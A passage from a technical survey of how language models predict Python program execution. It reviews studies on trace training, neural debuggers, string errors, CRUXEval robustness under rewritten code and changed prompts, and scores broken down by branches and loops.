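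No finite trace shows that a program will run forever. Copet and colleagues tested whether CWM could identify such programs in a set of 230, half of which never stop. Trace training gave no visible advantage. With reasoning in words, CWM and Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, each classified about 94% of the programs correctly. When the models answered at once, CWM scored 37% and Qwen3-32B 49%, both below the 50% they would have scored by always answering that the program stops.

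*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* trains a model on recorded execution traces rewritten as explanations in ordinary sentences. A language model writes the explanations, and the researchers discard any that end with the wrong output. This left about 80 million explanations for general functions and 115,000 for competition programs. Reinforcement learning then trains the model further to predict output.

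### A debugger that skips steps

Programmers usually use a *debugger* to pause a program at chosen points and inspect its variables, rather than going through a run line by line. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict what a debugger would show after each of the usual commands.

| Command | What the model must predict |
|---|---|
| Step into | The next state, inside another function if the line calls one |
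| Step over | The next state in the current function, after any call has finished |
| Step return | The state when the current function returns |
| Breakpoint | The state when the program next reaches a chosen line |
| Continue | How the program ends |

Suppose a line calls a function that takes fifty steps. Given the command "step into", the model predicts the first of those steps. Given "step over", it predicts the result of all fifty. To make the training data, the researchers arranged each run in the CWM traces as a tree, with the steps of a called function below the line that called it. They then moved through the tree with randomly chosen commands. This produced about 115 billion tokens, including runs in reverse, where the model has to suggest an earlier state that could have led to the present one.

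The 32-billion-weight CWM was trained further on 50 billion tokens of execution-trace data, and models with 1.8 billion weights were trained from scratch. The large model predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for the debugger commands "step into", "step over", "step return" and "breakpoint". Most of the mistakes in these experiments were in the values of variables, and the models usually predicted the next line correctly.

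A model can predict a CRUXEval output with a single jump to the end of the function, which is a form of direct prediction. With "step return", the large model got 77.9% right, whereas the original CWM scored 58.1% when answering immediately in trace format. With "breakpoint" the large model scored 83.2%, but that command includes the text of the return line, so the model no longer has to work out where the function ends. The best small model scored 48.0% with "step return" and 57.7% with "breakpoint".

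Training on jumps therefore taught the model to handle short functions without writing out most of the steps. Beck and colleagues also gave the models some of the intermediate states and had them skip the rest. Accuracy fell as the models skipped a larger share of the run, and fell faster for the small models. The single-jump scores don't show whether a model goes through the skipped steps internally or uses a shortcut.

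### Strings and overlong traces

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines the mistakes CWM makes when it writes full traces. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per trace, the model got 85.0% of the 800 CRUXEval outputs right, got 14.2% wrong, and ran out of tokens on 0.8%.

Strings made up 46% of the expected outputs on the benchmark but 73% of the model's wrong answers. This works out to an error rate of about 22% on functions that return a string and 7% on the others. On HumanEval, another set of Python functions, strings made up 17% of the expected outputs and 44% of the wrong answers, although there were only 32 wrong answers.

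Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. A language model receives text as tokens, not individual characters, and the same characters can form different tokens in different places. In one failed example, the program splits the text `a-.-.b` wherever `-.` occurs. On its own, `-.` is a single token, but the longer text is tokenized as `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.` and `b`, so that token never appears. The correct result is `'a'`, an empty string and `'b'`, but the model put `'-'` in the middle.

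Rahmani also tested chains of simple functions, where each function takes the result of the one before. The number of functions in a chain is its depth.

| Data in the chain | Depth | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, lists and five other types | 5 | 100% |
| Strings | 2 | 75% |
| Strings | 3 | 58% |
| Strings | 4 | 39% |
| Strings | 5 | 25% |

The string chains used only functions that the model got right at least 90% of the time when tested alone, and its average on these was 95.3%. Five independent steps at that rate would all succeed about 79% of the time, so the fall to 25% is much steeper than single-step errors alone would produce. One likely reason is that the strings get longer and more unusual as the functions are applied. For example, a function that puts a hyphen between all the letters nearly doubles the length of its input.

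Differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap between CWM's performance on strings and on other data. The pool of string functions included several with loops, while the other functions are all one-line operations, such as doubling a number or adding an item to a list, and some do nothing at all. The results still show that CWM is unreliable on chains of string operations.

Rahmani also rewrote the failed programs so that their traces would show more intermediate values. Some rewrites replaced a string search with a loop over single characters. Accuracy on CRUXEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4%, but accuracy on string chains of depth 5 rose only from 25% to 28%. The rewriting covered only a few string operations and lengthened the traces, so the small gain on string chains is only weak evidence against the token-based explanation.

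Long traces are a problem even when every step is easy. On CRUXEval, a CWM step takes about 23 tokens on average, so 8,000 tokens hold roughly 350 steps. Nested loops that compare each character of a 30-character string with itself and every later character run the inner loop's body 465 times. At two or more steps each time, that is at least 930 steps, so CWM would run out of tokens less than halfway through.

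CWM can generate an overlong trace even for a short run. One of the examples loops over a copy of part of a list while inserting items into the original. The copy doesn't grow, so Python finishes quickly, and the correct output has three items. CWM kept generating until it reached the token limit, apparently as if the loop were running over the growing list. Rahmani counts this as a failure of length, but the underlying mistake seems to be about when the loop ends.

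### Finding the next instruction

Rahmani's other main test is the five-cup problem from earlier, written in Python. Each program sets five variables and then rearranges them with up to 128 lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. CWM writes the new values after every line, so it only has to do one rearrangement at a time, and the theoretical limit on answering in a single pass doesn't apply.

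Even so, accuracy collapsed on programs with more than 64 rearrangements. The errors usually began when CWM wrote the wrong next line. In a smaller example with three variables, the values of `a`, `b` and `c` are 6, 8 and 6, and the next line of the program is `a, b, c = b, a, c`. CWM wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b` and gave the new values as 6, 6 and 8, which are correct for the line it wrote.

Rahmani then supplied the correct line at every step, so CWM had to predict only the values. It now got the final values right in 90% of programs with 128 rearrangements. If errors were independent, that would be fewer than one error per thousand steps.

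These programs contain no branches, so finding the next instruction only means copying the next line of the text. The difficulty is keeping one's place among many similar lines. CWM's trace format may make this harder, because it indicates the current position only by repeating the text of the current line. Five variables can be rearranged in only 120 ways, so a list of 128 rearrangements must contain repeats. When CWM has just written a line that occurs twice, it can't determine from that line alone which copy it has reached. CodeExecutor's traces include line numbers, which would remove the ambiguity, but Rahmani doesn't test whether they would help CWM.

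On ordinary functions, by contrast, models make more mistakes on variables than on the next line. The line-level model in Execution Tuning predicted the next line correctly 99.5% of the time and the variables 97.7% of the time, and the neural debuggers also made most of their mistakes on variables. So applying an instruction and finding the next one are separate abilities, and a model can do either one well while failing at the other.

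Whether a model can sustain a long run depends on both, and also on the scratchpad format. Compact scratchpads did better than dynamic ones on the short CRUXEval functions but worse on the Collatz function, although the two formats record the same lines. Good performance on single steps is therefore not enough to predict how far a model will get through a long run.

### Whether the answer comes from the written trace

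A model could write a plausible trace and still get its answer some other way. Right answers after wrong traces would be one sign of this, and they were common in the scratchpad experiments when training data was scarce. When trained on only the 374 MBPP problems, the model gave the right output for 24.6% of test inputs but a fully correct trace for only 6.7%, so nearly three-quarters of its right answers followed a trace with a mistake. With the largest training set, the figures were 46.0% and 41.9%, and that share fell to about 9%. It was about 4% for the full scratchpad in Execution Tuning.

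Some of those mistakes may have been harmless, such as a wrong value for a variable that the program never used again. Even a model that writes a flawless trace for a short function might have been able to give the answer without it, since the neural debugger correctly predicted 77.9% of CRUXEval outputs with no intermediate states.

For addition, at least, the benefit of traces came from writing the steps down at test time rather than from the extra feedback they give the model during training. Nye and colleagues tested this by training models to write out the carrying when adding long numbers, then training them to give the sum directly. These models did no better than ones that had never seen the written steps.

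The evidence that a model's answer depends on the trace is stronger for long runs. When the model with a dynamic scratchpad worked through the Collatz sequence from 3038, its input at each step was only the program and the latest state, so its answer had to depend on the states it had written. The permutation test adds evidence from changes to the trace itself. When CWM wrote the wrong instructions, its values followed them, and when Rahmani substituted the right ones, the values became accurate.

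This evidence doesn't automatically carry over to explanations in words. The reinforcement learning stage of *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* rewards the model for predicting the right output, which doesn't directly reward accurate intermediate statements. One could test such explanations by changing a value halfway through and checking whether the final answer changes to match. Even if it did, the text would show only the states the model passes through. When a model writes that v0 goes from 12 to 24, it may have doubled the number or recalled a familiar pair, and the trace would look the same.

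## How accuracy varies with branches, loops and other instructions

On the CRUXEval benchmark, CWM made most of its mistakes on functions that return strings. Comparing accuracy across more kinds of instructions requires a varied set of programs and a separate score for each kind. Researchers who make this comparison with language models usually start from CRUXEval.

### How CRUXEval works

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built the *CRUXEval* benchmark from functions written by the language model Code Llama 34B. They gave the model the name of one of 69 built-in Python methods and asked for a function that uses it, along with five test inputs. This produced 102,000 functions. They then removed any that needed heavy arithmetic, ran for more than two seconds or raised an *exception*, an error that stops a Python program unless the code handles it. They drew 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines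 from the rest. They thought a good programmer could work out each answer in about a minute without taking notes. Of the 69 methods, 47 operate on strings, so the benchmark tests string handling far more than arithmetic.

For output prediction, the model sees a function and one input and must give the exact return value. One function takes a list called `nums`, stores its length as `count`, and runs this loop before returning the list:

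`for i in range(-count+1, 0): nums.append(nums[i])`

Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so `nums[-1]` is the last item. For the input [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], the loop runs four times.

| Pass | i | List before the pass | Item added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1 | 6 |
| 2 | −3 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6 | 3 |
| 3 | −2 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3 | 6 |
| 4 | −1 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6 | 6 |

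The correct output ends in 6, 3, 6, 6. GPT-4's answer ended in 6, 1, 3, 1, which are the last four items of the original list. GPT-4 got the number of passes right, but its answer would be correct only if the list stayed the same while the loop ran.

GPT-4 got 63.4% of outputs right when it answered immediately and 81.9% when it reasoned in words first. Code Llama 34B gained much less from reasoning, improving from 41.1% to 46.0%. Gu and colleagues don't give separate scores for branches and loops, but GPT-4 failed on some very simple branches. One function returns "Half Life" if a number is between 0 and 1000 and isn't 6174, and "Not found" otherwise. The correct output for 6173 is "Not found", but GPT-4 consistently answered "Half Life", even with reasoning.

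### New inputs and rewritten code

By 2026 the best models scored about 99% on CRUXEval. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, checked whether this accuracy holds under changes to the inputs and the code. They tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and three commercial ones, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers made new inputs by using software to alter the original ones at random while keeping their type, so that a list of numbers remained a list of numbers. For 684 functions, the software found ten new inputs each that ran without an error. In a separate test, the researchers kept the original inputs and changed the code. They swapped operands or blocks, exchanged for-loops and while-loops, or inserted code that has no effect on the output. They also gave variables unrelated names that were common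 in 50 popular Python projects. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs for six of the models. The fourth column instead shows the percentage of functions for which the model predicted the correct output on every input.

| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Every input right | Rewritten code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 40.9 | 41.8 | 16.8 | 43.0 | 40.5 |
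| DeepSeek R1 distilled 8B | 64.9 | 62.9 | 29.7 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3 | 65.1 | 33.5 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

Most models did about as well on the new inputs as on the old ones. GPT-5.2 was the exception, losing almost 20 percentage points.

The fourth column shows that errors cluster in particular functions. If GPT-5.2's errors on new inputs were independent, it would get all ten inputs right for only about 10% of functions, but it did so for 56%. Under the same assumption, Nemotron 14B would get all ten right for about 1% of functions, but it did so for 33.5%. A model apparently handles some functions reliably and others badly, so it is worth looking for the features that make a function hard.

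Spiess and colleagues exchanged for-loops and while-loops, which keeps the computation the same and could have allowed a direct comparison of the two. But they report a single score for all four kinds of rewrite, so we can't tell which kind caused Nemotron 14B's 11-point drop or GPT-5 Nano's 9-point drop. Renaming lowered both models' scores by less.

### Exceptions and the wording of the question

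Some of the altered inputs made functions fail, for example by making them look up the fifth item of a three-item list. Spiess and colleagues collected 834 of these cases and had the commercial models predict the result. The standard CRUXEval prompt calls for a plain value and doesn't mention exceptions, so the researchers also tried a second prompt, with one example and an instruction to give the type and message of any exception. A third prompt added an instruction to track the type of every variable.

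| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt that mentions exceptions | Exceptions and types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6% | 98.2% | 98.9% |

The jump from about 15% to 81% means GPT-5.2's low score came mostly from the wording of the question. The model could often recognise that a function would fail, but it usually gave an ordinary value when the prompt asked for one.

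Scores under the standard prompt also differ by kind of exception. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of KeyErrors, which occur when a program looks up a missing dictionary key, but no more than 25% of any other kind. The gap may be an artefact of the scoring, which accepted an answer if the error's message appeared anywhere in it. In Python, the message of a KeyError is normally just the missing key. Answers had to repeat the function's input, which often contains that key, so a wrong answer could easily be marked correct.

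Infinite loops were difficult even for the better models. In 36 cases from 11 functions, the new input made a while-loop run forever. With the standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 64% of them, GPT-5 Nano 28% and GPT-5.2 none.

### The GPT-5.2 anomaly

Spiess and colleagues also used the prompt about exceptions and types on inputs that run normally. The scores of GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed, but GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original inputs fell by 23 points.

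| What changed | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| Inputs | 79.6% |
| Code rewritten | 76.4% |
| Variables renamed | 75.8% |
| Prompt | 76.2% |
| Prompt and inputs | 76.0% |

Any single change lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to between 75% and 80%. Changing both the prompt and the inputs did not lower accuracy more than changing the prompt alone, so the 99.1% is the unusual result.

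CRUXEval has been public since January 2024, so GPT-5.2 may have memorised the answers. That would explain why new inputs and new variable names lowered its score. Memorisation explains the effect of the prompt less well, because the function and its input did not change. For memorisation to explain that effect, the model would have to recall the answers only when the surrounding instructions were also familiar.

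The models may also have differed in how much they reasoned before answering. Both prompts forbid any extra output, so a model can work through the steps only in a separate reasoning stage, if it has one. Spiess and colleagues left the commercial models on their default settings and don't report how much each one reasoned. If GPT-5.2 reasoned little by default and GPT-5 Nano reasoned more, that could explain why the smaller model did better on new inputs. CWM scored about 67% when it answered at once and 94% after reasoning, so a score in the high seventies is also plausible for a strong model that answers at once. But a fixed setting can't explain the 99.1%. Most of the figures would fit a model that gets about 76% right without reasoning and has also memorised answers, although the study doesn't test this.

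The new prompt also led GPT-5.2 to predict an exception that didn't occur in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. If these errors were spread evenly, they would account for most of the small drop on new inputs but only a fraction of the 23-point drop on the original ones. Spiess and colleagues say the cause of the remaining errors is unclear. They suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be more robust because it is a compressed version of GPT-5, and compression can reduce overfitting. But they are guessing about how OpenAI made the model, and compression wouldn't explain why a new prompt hurt GPT-5.2 so much. Repeating the test with small changes to the prompt, while recording the amount of reasoning, would help separate these explanations.

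### The number of decisions in a run

Spiess and colleagues traced every run and counted the *decisions* in its loops. If a for-loop contains the line `if x > 5 and y < 3`, each pass counts as three decisions, one for the loop itself and one for each comparison, so two passes count as six. The table combines the predictions of all 14 models.

| Decisions in the run | Correct outputs | Different functions |
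|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 58.5% | 462 |
| 2–3 | 55.5% | 208 |
| 4 | 47.5% | 104 |
| 5 | 45.2% | 116 |
| 6–7 | 48.1% | 134 |
| 8–10 | 48.5% | 127 |
| 11–15 | 48.4% | 130 |
| 16–27 | 44.8% | 102 |
| 28–613 | 33.7% | 75 |

Accuracy falls quickly over the first few decisions, recovers slightly, and stays almost level until about 15. It is much lower in the last group, but that group contains only 75 functions.

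Overall, the number of decisions is only weakly related to whether a prediction is correct. The rank-biserial correlation is −0.129, where −1 would mean that every correct prediction involved fewer decisions than every wrong one, and 0 would mean no tendency either way. A randomly chosen correct prediction has fewer decisions than a randomly chosen wrong one about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. For individual models, the correlation ranged from −0.314 for Nemotron 14B to +0.273 for Gemini 3 Pro, with a median of −0.167.

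Gemini's positive value means its mistakes tended to come from runs with fewer decisions. However, it made only about 50 mistakes in the main test, on about 20 functions. A few functions that are hard for some other reason could produce this result, so it isn't good evidence that long loops are easier for Gemini. The result does suggest that loops caused few of its errors on code this short.

The decision count combines several things that could make a program hard to predict. A run with 28 decisions might be a simple loop with 28 passes and no branches, or a loop with seven passes and three comparisons in each, for 21 comparisons in total. A program with more passes also executes more instructions and often has longer inputs and outputs. The loop that adds 920 eight times has eight decisions, even though one multiplication can replace it.

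The groups also contain largely different functions, so one group may have harder string operations than another. The lowest group may also include functions with an if-else outside any loop, because Spiess and colleagues describe counting decisions only in loops. A cleaner test would keep the computation the same and change only how it is written. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) does this by pairing programs that use a for-loop with programs that write out the same steps.

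### Breakdowns by programming construct

Liu and Jabbarvand (2025), in *A Tool for In-depth Analysis of Code Execution Reasoning*, used their tool ExeRScope to label programs by whether they contain if-statements, for-loops, while-loops, exception handling, nested ifs or nested loops. They applied it to the predictions of six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 1,450 Python programs from four benchmarks. The models, especially the smaller open ones, handled if-statements better than loops. The models also struggled with nested ifs and nested loops, and accuracy tended to fall as loops ran for more iterations.

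Naïr and colleagues found the opposite with their tiny transformers, but the two results are compatible because neither study matched its programs for difficulty. In ordinary benchmark code, loops often contain other instructions, including branches, and repeat them many times. ExeRScope can also give one program several labels, so errors on programs with a for-loop may not come from the loop.

CodeMind and REval, two other evaluation frameworks, provide less detail about individual instructions. In *CodeMind*, Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand (2024) examined the mistakes of 13 models, which in the latest version include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1. Common causes of failure were nested constructs, complicated branch and loop conditions, mixtures of arithmetic and logic, and calls to library functions. REval tests whether models can predict if a given line runs, what a variable contains after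 it, which line runs next and what the program outputs. These tasks distinguish control-flow mistakes from mistakes about values, but they don't show whether a mistake involved a loop or a branch.

### Loops and branches in real-world code

In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) scored predictions about loops and branches separately. They took functions from older benchmarks and popular open-source projects, and rated each on nine measures of complexity, such as nesting depth and the number of calls to outside libraries. They kept functions that were clearly simple or clearly complex on most measures. No program from CRUXEval or the other older benchmarks was in the complex group.

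The study tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and CWM, each in a version that reasons more and one that reasons less. For a branch, the model had to say whether the program takes it. For a loop, it had to give the values of the loop variable and the collection being looped over. These two tests used 100 simple and 100 complex functions, and the output test used 250 of each. The table shows averages over the ten versions.

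| What the model had to get right | Simple code | Complex code |
|---|---|---|
| The output | 72.3% | 36.1% |
| Every loop in the function | 41.1% | 20.2% |
| Every branch in the function | 71.5% | 22.9% |
| Loops, counted one by one | 41.9% | 24.6% |
| Branches, counted one by one | 75.7% | 48.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro with more reasoning had the best scores. It got every branch right in 80% of simple functions and 30% of complex ones, and every loop right in 54% and 26%.

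In simple code, the models scored 71.5% on branches and 41.1% on loops, but this gap doesn't show that they follow branches better than loops. A branch question has only two possible answers, so random guessing would get half of the individual branches right, while guessing the values in a loop almost never works. On complex code, the models' average for individual branches was slightly below half.

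More branches in a function also give a model more chances to make a mistake, as more digits do under exact match. If a model predicted each branch with 75% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all four branches of a function right only 32% of the time. Complex functions usually have more branches, so part of the fall from 71.5% to 22.9% would occur even if their individual branches were no harder to predict.

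Function calls add to the difficulty. Liu and colleagues counted the functions in each problem, including those that the main function calls directly or indirectly. Chains of calls were longer on average in the problems that models got wrong. Chain length correlated with success at −0.61 for predicting loops and −0.47 for predicting branches. But functions with long chains also tend to have more nesting and more complicated data, so calls may be only part of the reason.

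Two of the published mistakes show how a small error in control flow can make an answer wrong. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly predicted that a loop runs once, but gave the loop variable the value 1, although its range starts at 2. It then wrongly predicted that the program would raise an exception. In the other, Gemini 3 Pro had to evaluate a condition that is true if either of two values is infinite or "not a number" (NaN). One value was NaN, but Gemini checked only for infinity and took the wrong branch.

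### Finding an input that follows a given path

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, reversed the usual task of predicting what a program does with a given input. They gave a model the path of a run, listing the lines executed, the outcome of each condition and the number of each loop pass, and asked for an input that would make the program follow it. For example, suppose the Collatz function tripled an odd number and added one on the first pass, then halved the result four times and stopped at 1. The input must have been 5, which becomes 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

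The 509 paths came from solutions to LeetCode programming problems. The average path had 233 statements, including 103 if, while or for statements. The best model, o4-mini, found an input that matched the whole path 65.6% of the time. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, did so 46.8% of the time.

Accuracy was much lower on longer paths. On paths with fewer than 10 branch conditions, models with and without extended reasoning did about equally well. Between 10 and 50 conditions, the best reasoning models stayed above 60%, while the other models fell below 40% on paths with more than 30 conditions. Beyond 50 conditions, accuracy was below 40% for most path lengths, and the strongest models were no longer clearly better than weaker ones.

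Wang and colleagues then removed some of the information from the paths.

| Model | Full path | Without pass numbers | Without pass numbers or condition outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 65.6% | 50.3% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.4% | 53.8% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.8% | 37.9% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.6% | 45.8% | 15.3% |

Most models had trouble counting the passes themselves. The larger drop in the last column is more surprising, because the line listed after a condition usually shows whether the condition was true. The models often failed to use this information.

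The researchers also read the reasoning behind 50 of DeepSeek-R1's failures and noted the first mistake in each. The most common was misunderstanding a library function (13 cases). Others included misinterpreting a loop (7), misinterpreting a one-line if or list expression (6), and misremembering the outcome of a condition (5). Only one was a calculation error.

These results don't translate directly into accuracy on outputs. In the path study, the model is given the route and must find a value that satisfies every condition along it, whereas a model predicting an output is given the input and must work out which branches the program takes. Both tasks require keeping values consistent over many steps, and the path study shows that this gets harder on long runs even when the control flow is supplied.

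In another test, the models had to classify each path as possible, impossible, or leading to a division by zero. Extended reasoning did not help. DeepSeek-R1 classified 36% of 2,010 paths correctly, while always answering "division by zero" would have scored 72%. In one example, it found the division by zero but kept reasoning about a condition the program would never reach, and changed its answer to "impossible".

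### Short and long runs of the same program

The studies above mostly compare different programs. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, compared two runs of the same program, with one input that leads to a short run and another that leads to a longer one. On the longer run, they also asked the models for the values of several variables at a point inside a loop and just after it ended. Their 400 cases use Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to hard competition problems, and the models had no tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

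| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

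Reasoning affected accuracy more than run length did. GPT-5.6 Sol was more accurate on long runs with high reasoning than on short runs with minimal reasoning.

For the Python programs, Chen and colleagues compared each model's answers for a shorter and a longer run of the same code. Of 2,397 pairs of answers, 528 were correct only for the shorter run and 147 only for the longer one. Accuracy was 15.9 percentage points lower on the longer runs. The drop was larger, 22.8 points, for the four high-reasoning settings, which had more correct answers to lose.

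One of the programs shows why a long run isn't always hard to predict. Its loop reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates two counters and a total. For a 0, it takes a branch that sets the first counter to 1 and the second to the sum of the old counters. For a 1, it takes another branch that sets the first counter to the old second counter and the second to the old first counter plus 1. After either branch, it adds the new second counter to the total. The short input has 5 characters, and the long one repeats "01" 501 times.

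| Character read | First counter | Second counter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

The total after each successive "01" is 2, 6 and then 12, which equal 1 × 2, 2 × 3 and 3 × 4. After 501 repetitions it is 501 × 502 = 251,502, the correct output. A model that detects this pattern can skip more than a thousand passes, each with a branch. An irregular string of the same length would require the same number of passes but offer no such shortcut.

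Chen and colleagues stress that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of run length. A longer input can also make the program take different branches, produce larger numbers and give a longer answer. The questions about values inside and after the loop also require the model to get several values right at once and give them in a fixed format. Low scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence that a model reached the final output without tracking the variables.

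Among different programs within each kind of question, longer runs were not clearly harder. Doubling the number of steps multiplied the odds of an error by 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11). Errors also had no consistent link to the number of independent routes through a program, although Liu and Jabbarvand had found such a link in simpler benchmarks. Nearly all competition programs have plenty of branches and loops, so other differences, such as whether the loop has a shortcut, may matter more there.

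### Scores by instruction type

No study covers all of these instructions with the same models and the same question, so most of the scores in the next table can't be compared with each other. The last column lists the reasonable comparisons. Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of an instruction, because the programs also differ in other ways. Where a row has two scores, they are in the same order as in the third column.

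| Instruction type | Models | Setting | Score | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line code | Transformers with under a million weights, Naïr and colleagues | Output, simple or advanced arithmetic | 96.7%, 87.3% | Other rows from Naïr and colleagues |
| Mostly straight-line code, at most one decision | 14 models, Spiess and colleagues | Output | 58.5% | Row for over 27 decisions |
| If-else | Transformers with under a million weights, Naïr and colleagues | Output, without or with arithmetic | 58.4%, 50.3% | Other rows from Naïr and colleagues |
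| If-else | Ten settings, Liu and colleagues | Every branch outcome, simple or complex code | 71.5%, 22.9% | Only within this row |
| For | Transformers with under a million weights, Naïr and colleagues | Output, without or with arithmetic | 83.7%, 73.2% | Other rows from Naïr and colleagues |
| For and while | Ten settings, Liu and colleagues | Values in every loop, simple or complex code | 41.1%, 20.2% | Only within this row |
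| Loops with over 27 decisions | 14 models, Spiess and colleagues | Output | 33.7% | Row for at most one decision |
| While, infinite | Gemini 3 Pro, Spiess and colleagues | Recognising the infinite loop, standard prompt | 63.9% | Gemini's 48.6% on all exceptions |
| Nested loops | Llama 3.1 8B after further training, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues | Output, at once or after a compact trace | 47.3%, 77.4% | Only within this row |
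| Calls | Ten settings, Liu and colleagues | Correlation of call-chain length with success on loops or branches | −0.61, −0.47 | Not an accuracy score |
| Exceptions | Gemini 3 Pro, Spiess and colleagues | Standard prompt or one that mentions exceptions | 48.6%, 98.2% | GPT-5.2 on exceptions |
| Exceptions | GPT-5.2, Spiess and colleagues | Standard prompt or one that mentions exceptions | 14.8%, 80.6% | Gemini 3 Pro on exceptions |

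## Tests that rewrite programs or change the language's rules

Two kinds of test hold more constant than comparing different programs does. The first rewrites a program without changing what it does, so a model that applies execution semantics should give the same answer. The second keeps the program's text but changes the language's rules so that the correct output is different, and the model should change its answer to match.

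Neither prediction is strict. A rewritten program may take more steps, and each step is another chance for error. A model with the normal rules built in, like a pocket calculator, could also pass every rewriting test and still fail when the rules change.

### Five ways to rewrite a program

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested nine models on rewritten versions of the 800 CRUXEval functions and 479 contest programs from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. They renamed variables, mirrored comparisons (`n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2`), swapped the two blocks of an if-else while negating its condition, and turned for-loops into while-loops. They also moved the last one or two passes of a while-loop below it as separate code, which is partial *loop unrolling*. The loop from the first worked program,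 which adds 920 to j eight times, would change as follows.

| For-loop | While-loop | While-loop with the last pass unrolled |
|---|---|---|
| `for x in range(8):` | `x = 0` | `x = 0` |
| `j += 920` | `while x < 8:` | `while x < 7:` |
| | `j += 920` | `j += 920` |
| | `x += 1` | `x += 1` |
| | | `if x < 8:` |
| | | `j += 920` |

All three versions leave j at 15944. The researchers ran every rewritten program to confirm it still passed its tests. Most models could retry a wrong answer up to about five times, so the scores are higher than they would be for a single attempt. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench programs that each of four models got right.

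| Version | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | SemCoder 7B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.6 | 48.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Variables renamed | 76.6 | 62.4 | 98.5 | 68.1 |
| Comparisons mirrored | 58.5 | 48.9 | 81.0 | 76.0 |
| If and else swapped | 50.7 | 40.3 | 78.3 | 71.4 |
| For-loops turned into while-loops | 49.1 | 40.1 | 72.4 | 55.3 |
| Last passes unrolled | 18.4 | 15.2 | 29.0 | 29.6 |

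Unrolling caused the largest fall for all nine models, 22 to 70 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 17 to 63 on CRUXEval. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that the models' predictions depend heavily on the code's surface form.

### Why unrolling might lower the score

Unrolling a loop completely would remove its control flow, which should make the program easier to follow. Partial unrolling keeps the loop and, in this form, adds a branch. It also makes the code longer, in a style programmers rarely use. It breaks the loop's regularity too, so a model that relies on multiplication has to compute 7 × 920 plus one more 920.

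But the scores suggest that only about 30% of the programs contained a loop that could be unrolled, and that the rest counted as failures. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 both fell to about 29%, and each of the nine models kept between 24% and 33% of its original score on LiveCodeBench. If unrolling made programs hard to follow, strong models would probably keep a larger share than weak ones. The paper gives each score as a percentage of the benchmark's programs and doesn't report how many programs each rewrite applied to.

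Other results support this reading. Mirroring comparisons cut GPT-5.2's score on CRUXEval from 86.0% to 47.9%. So large a drop is hard to believe for a model that can handle `x == 0`, but easy to explain if many functions contain no comparison to mirror. Gemini 3 fell from 76.8% to 29.1% on CRUXEval when for-loops became while-loops, yet Spiess and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro still got 95.8% right after a set of rewrites that included this one. Much of the reported fall from unrolling may therefore come from how the programs were counted. Comparing scores on the original and unrolled versions, using only programs that have both, would settle the question.

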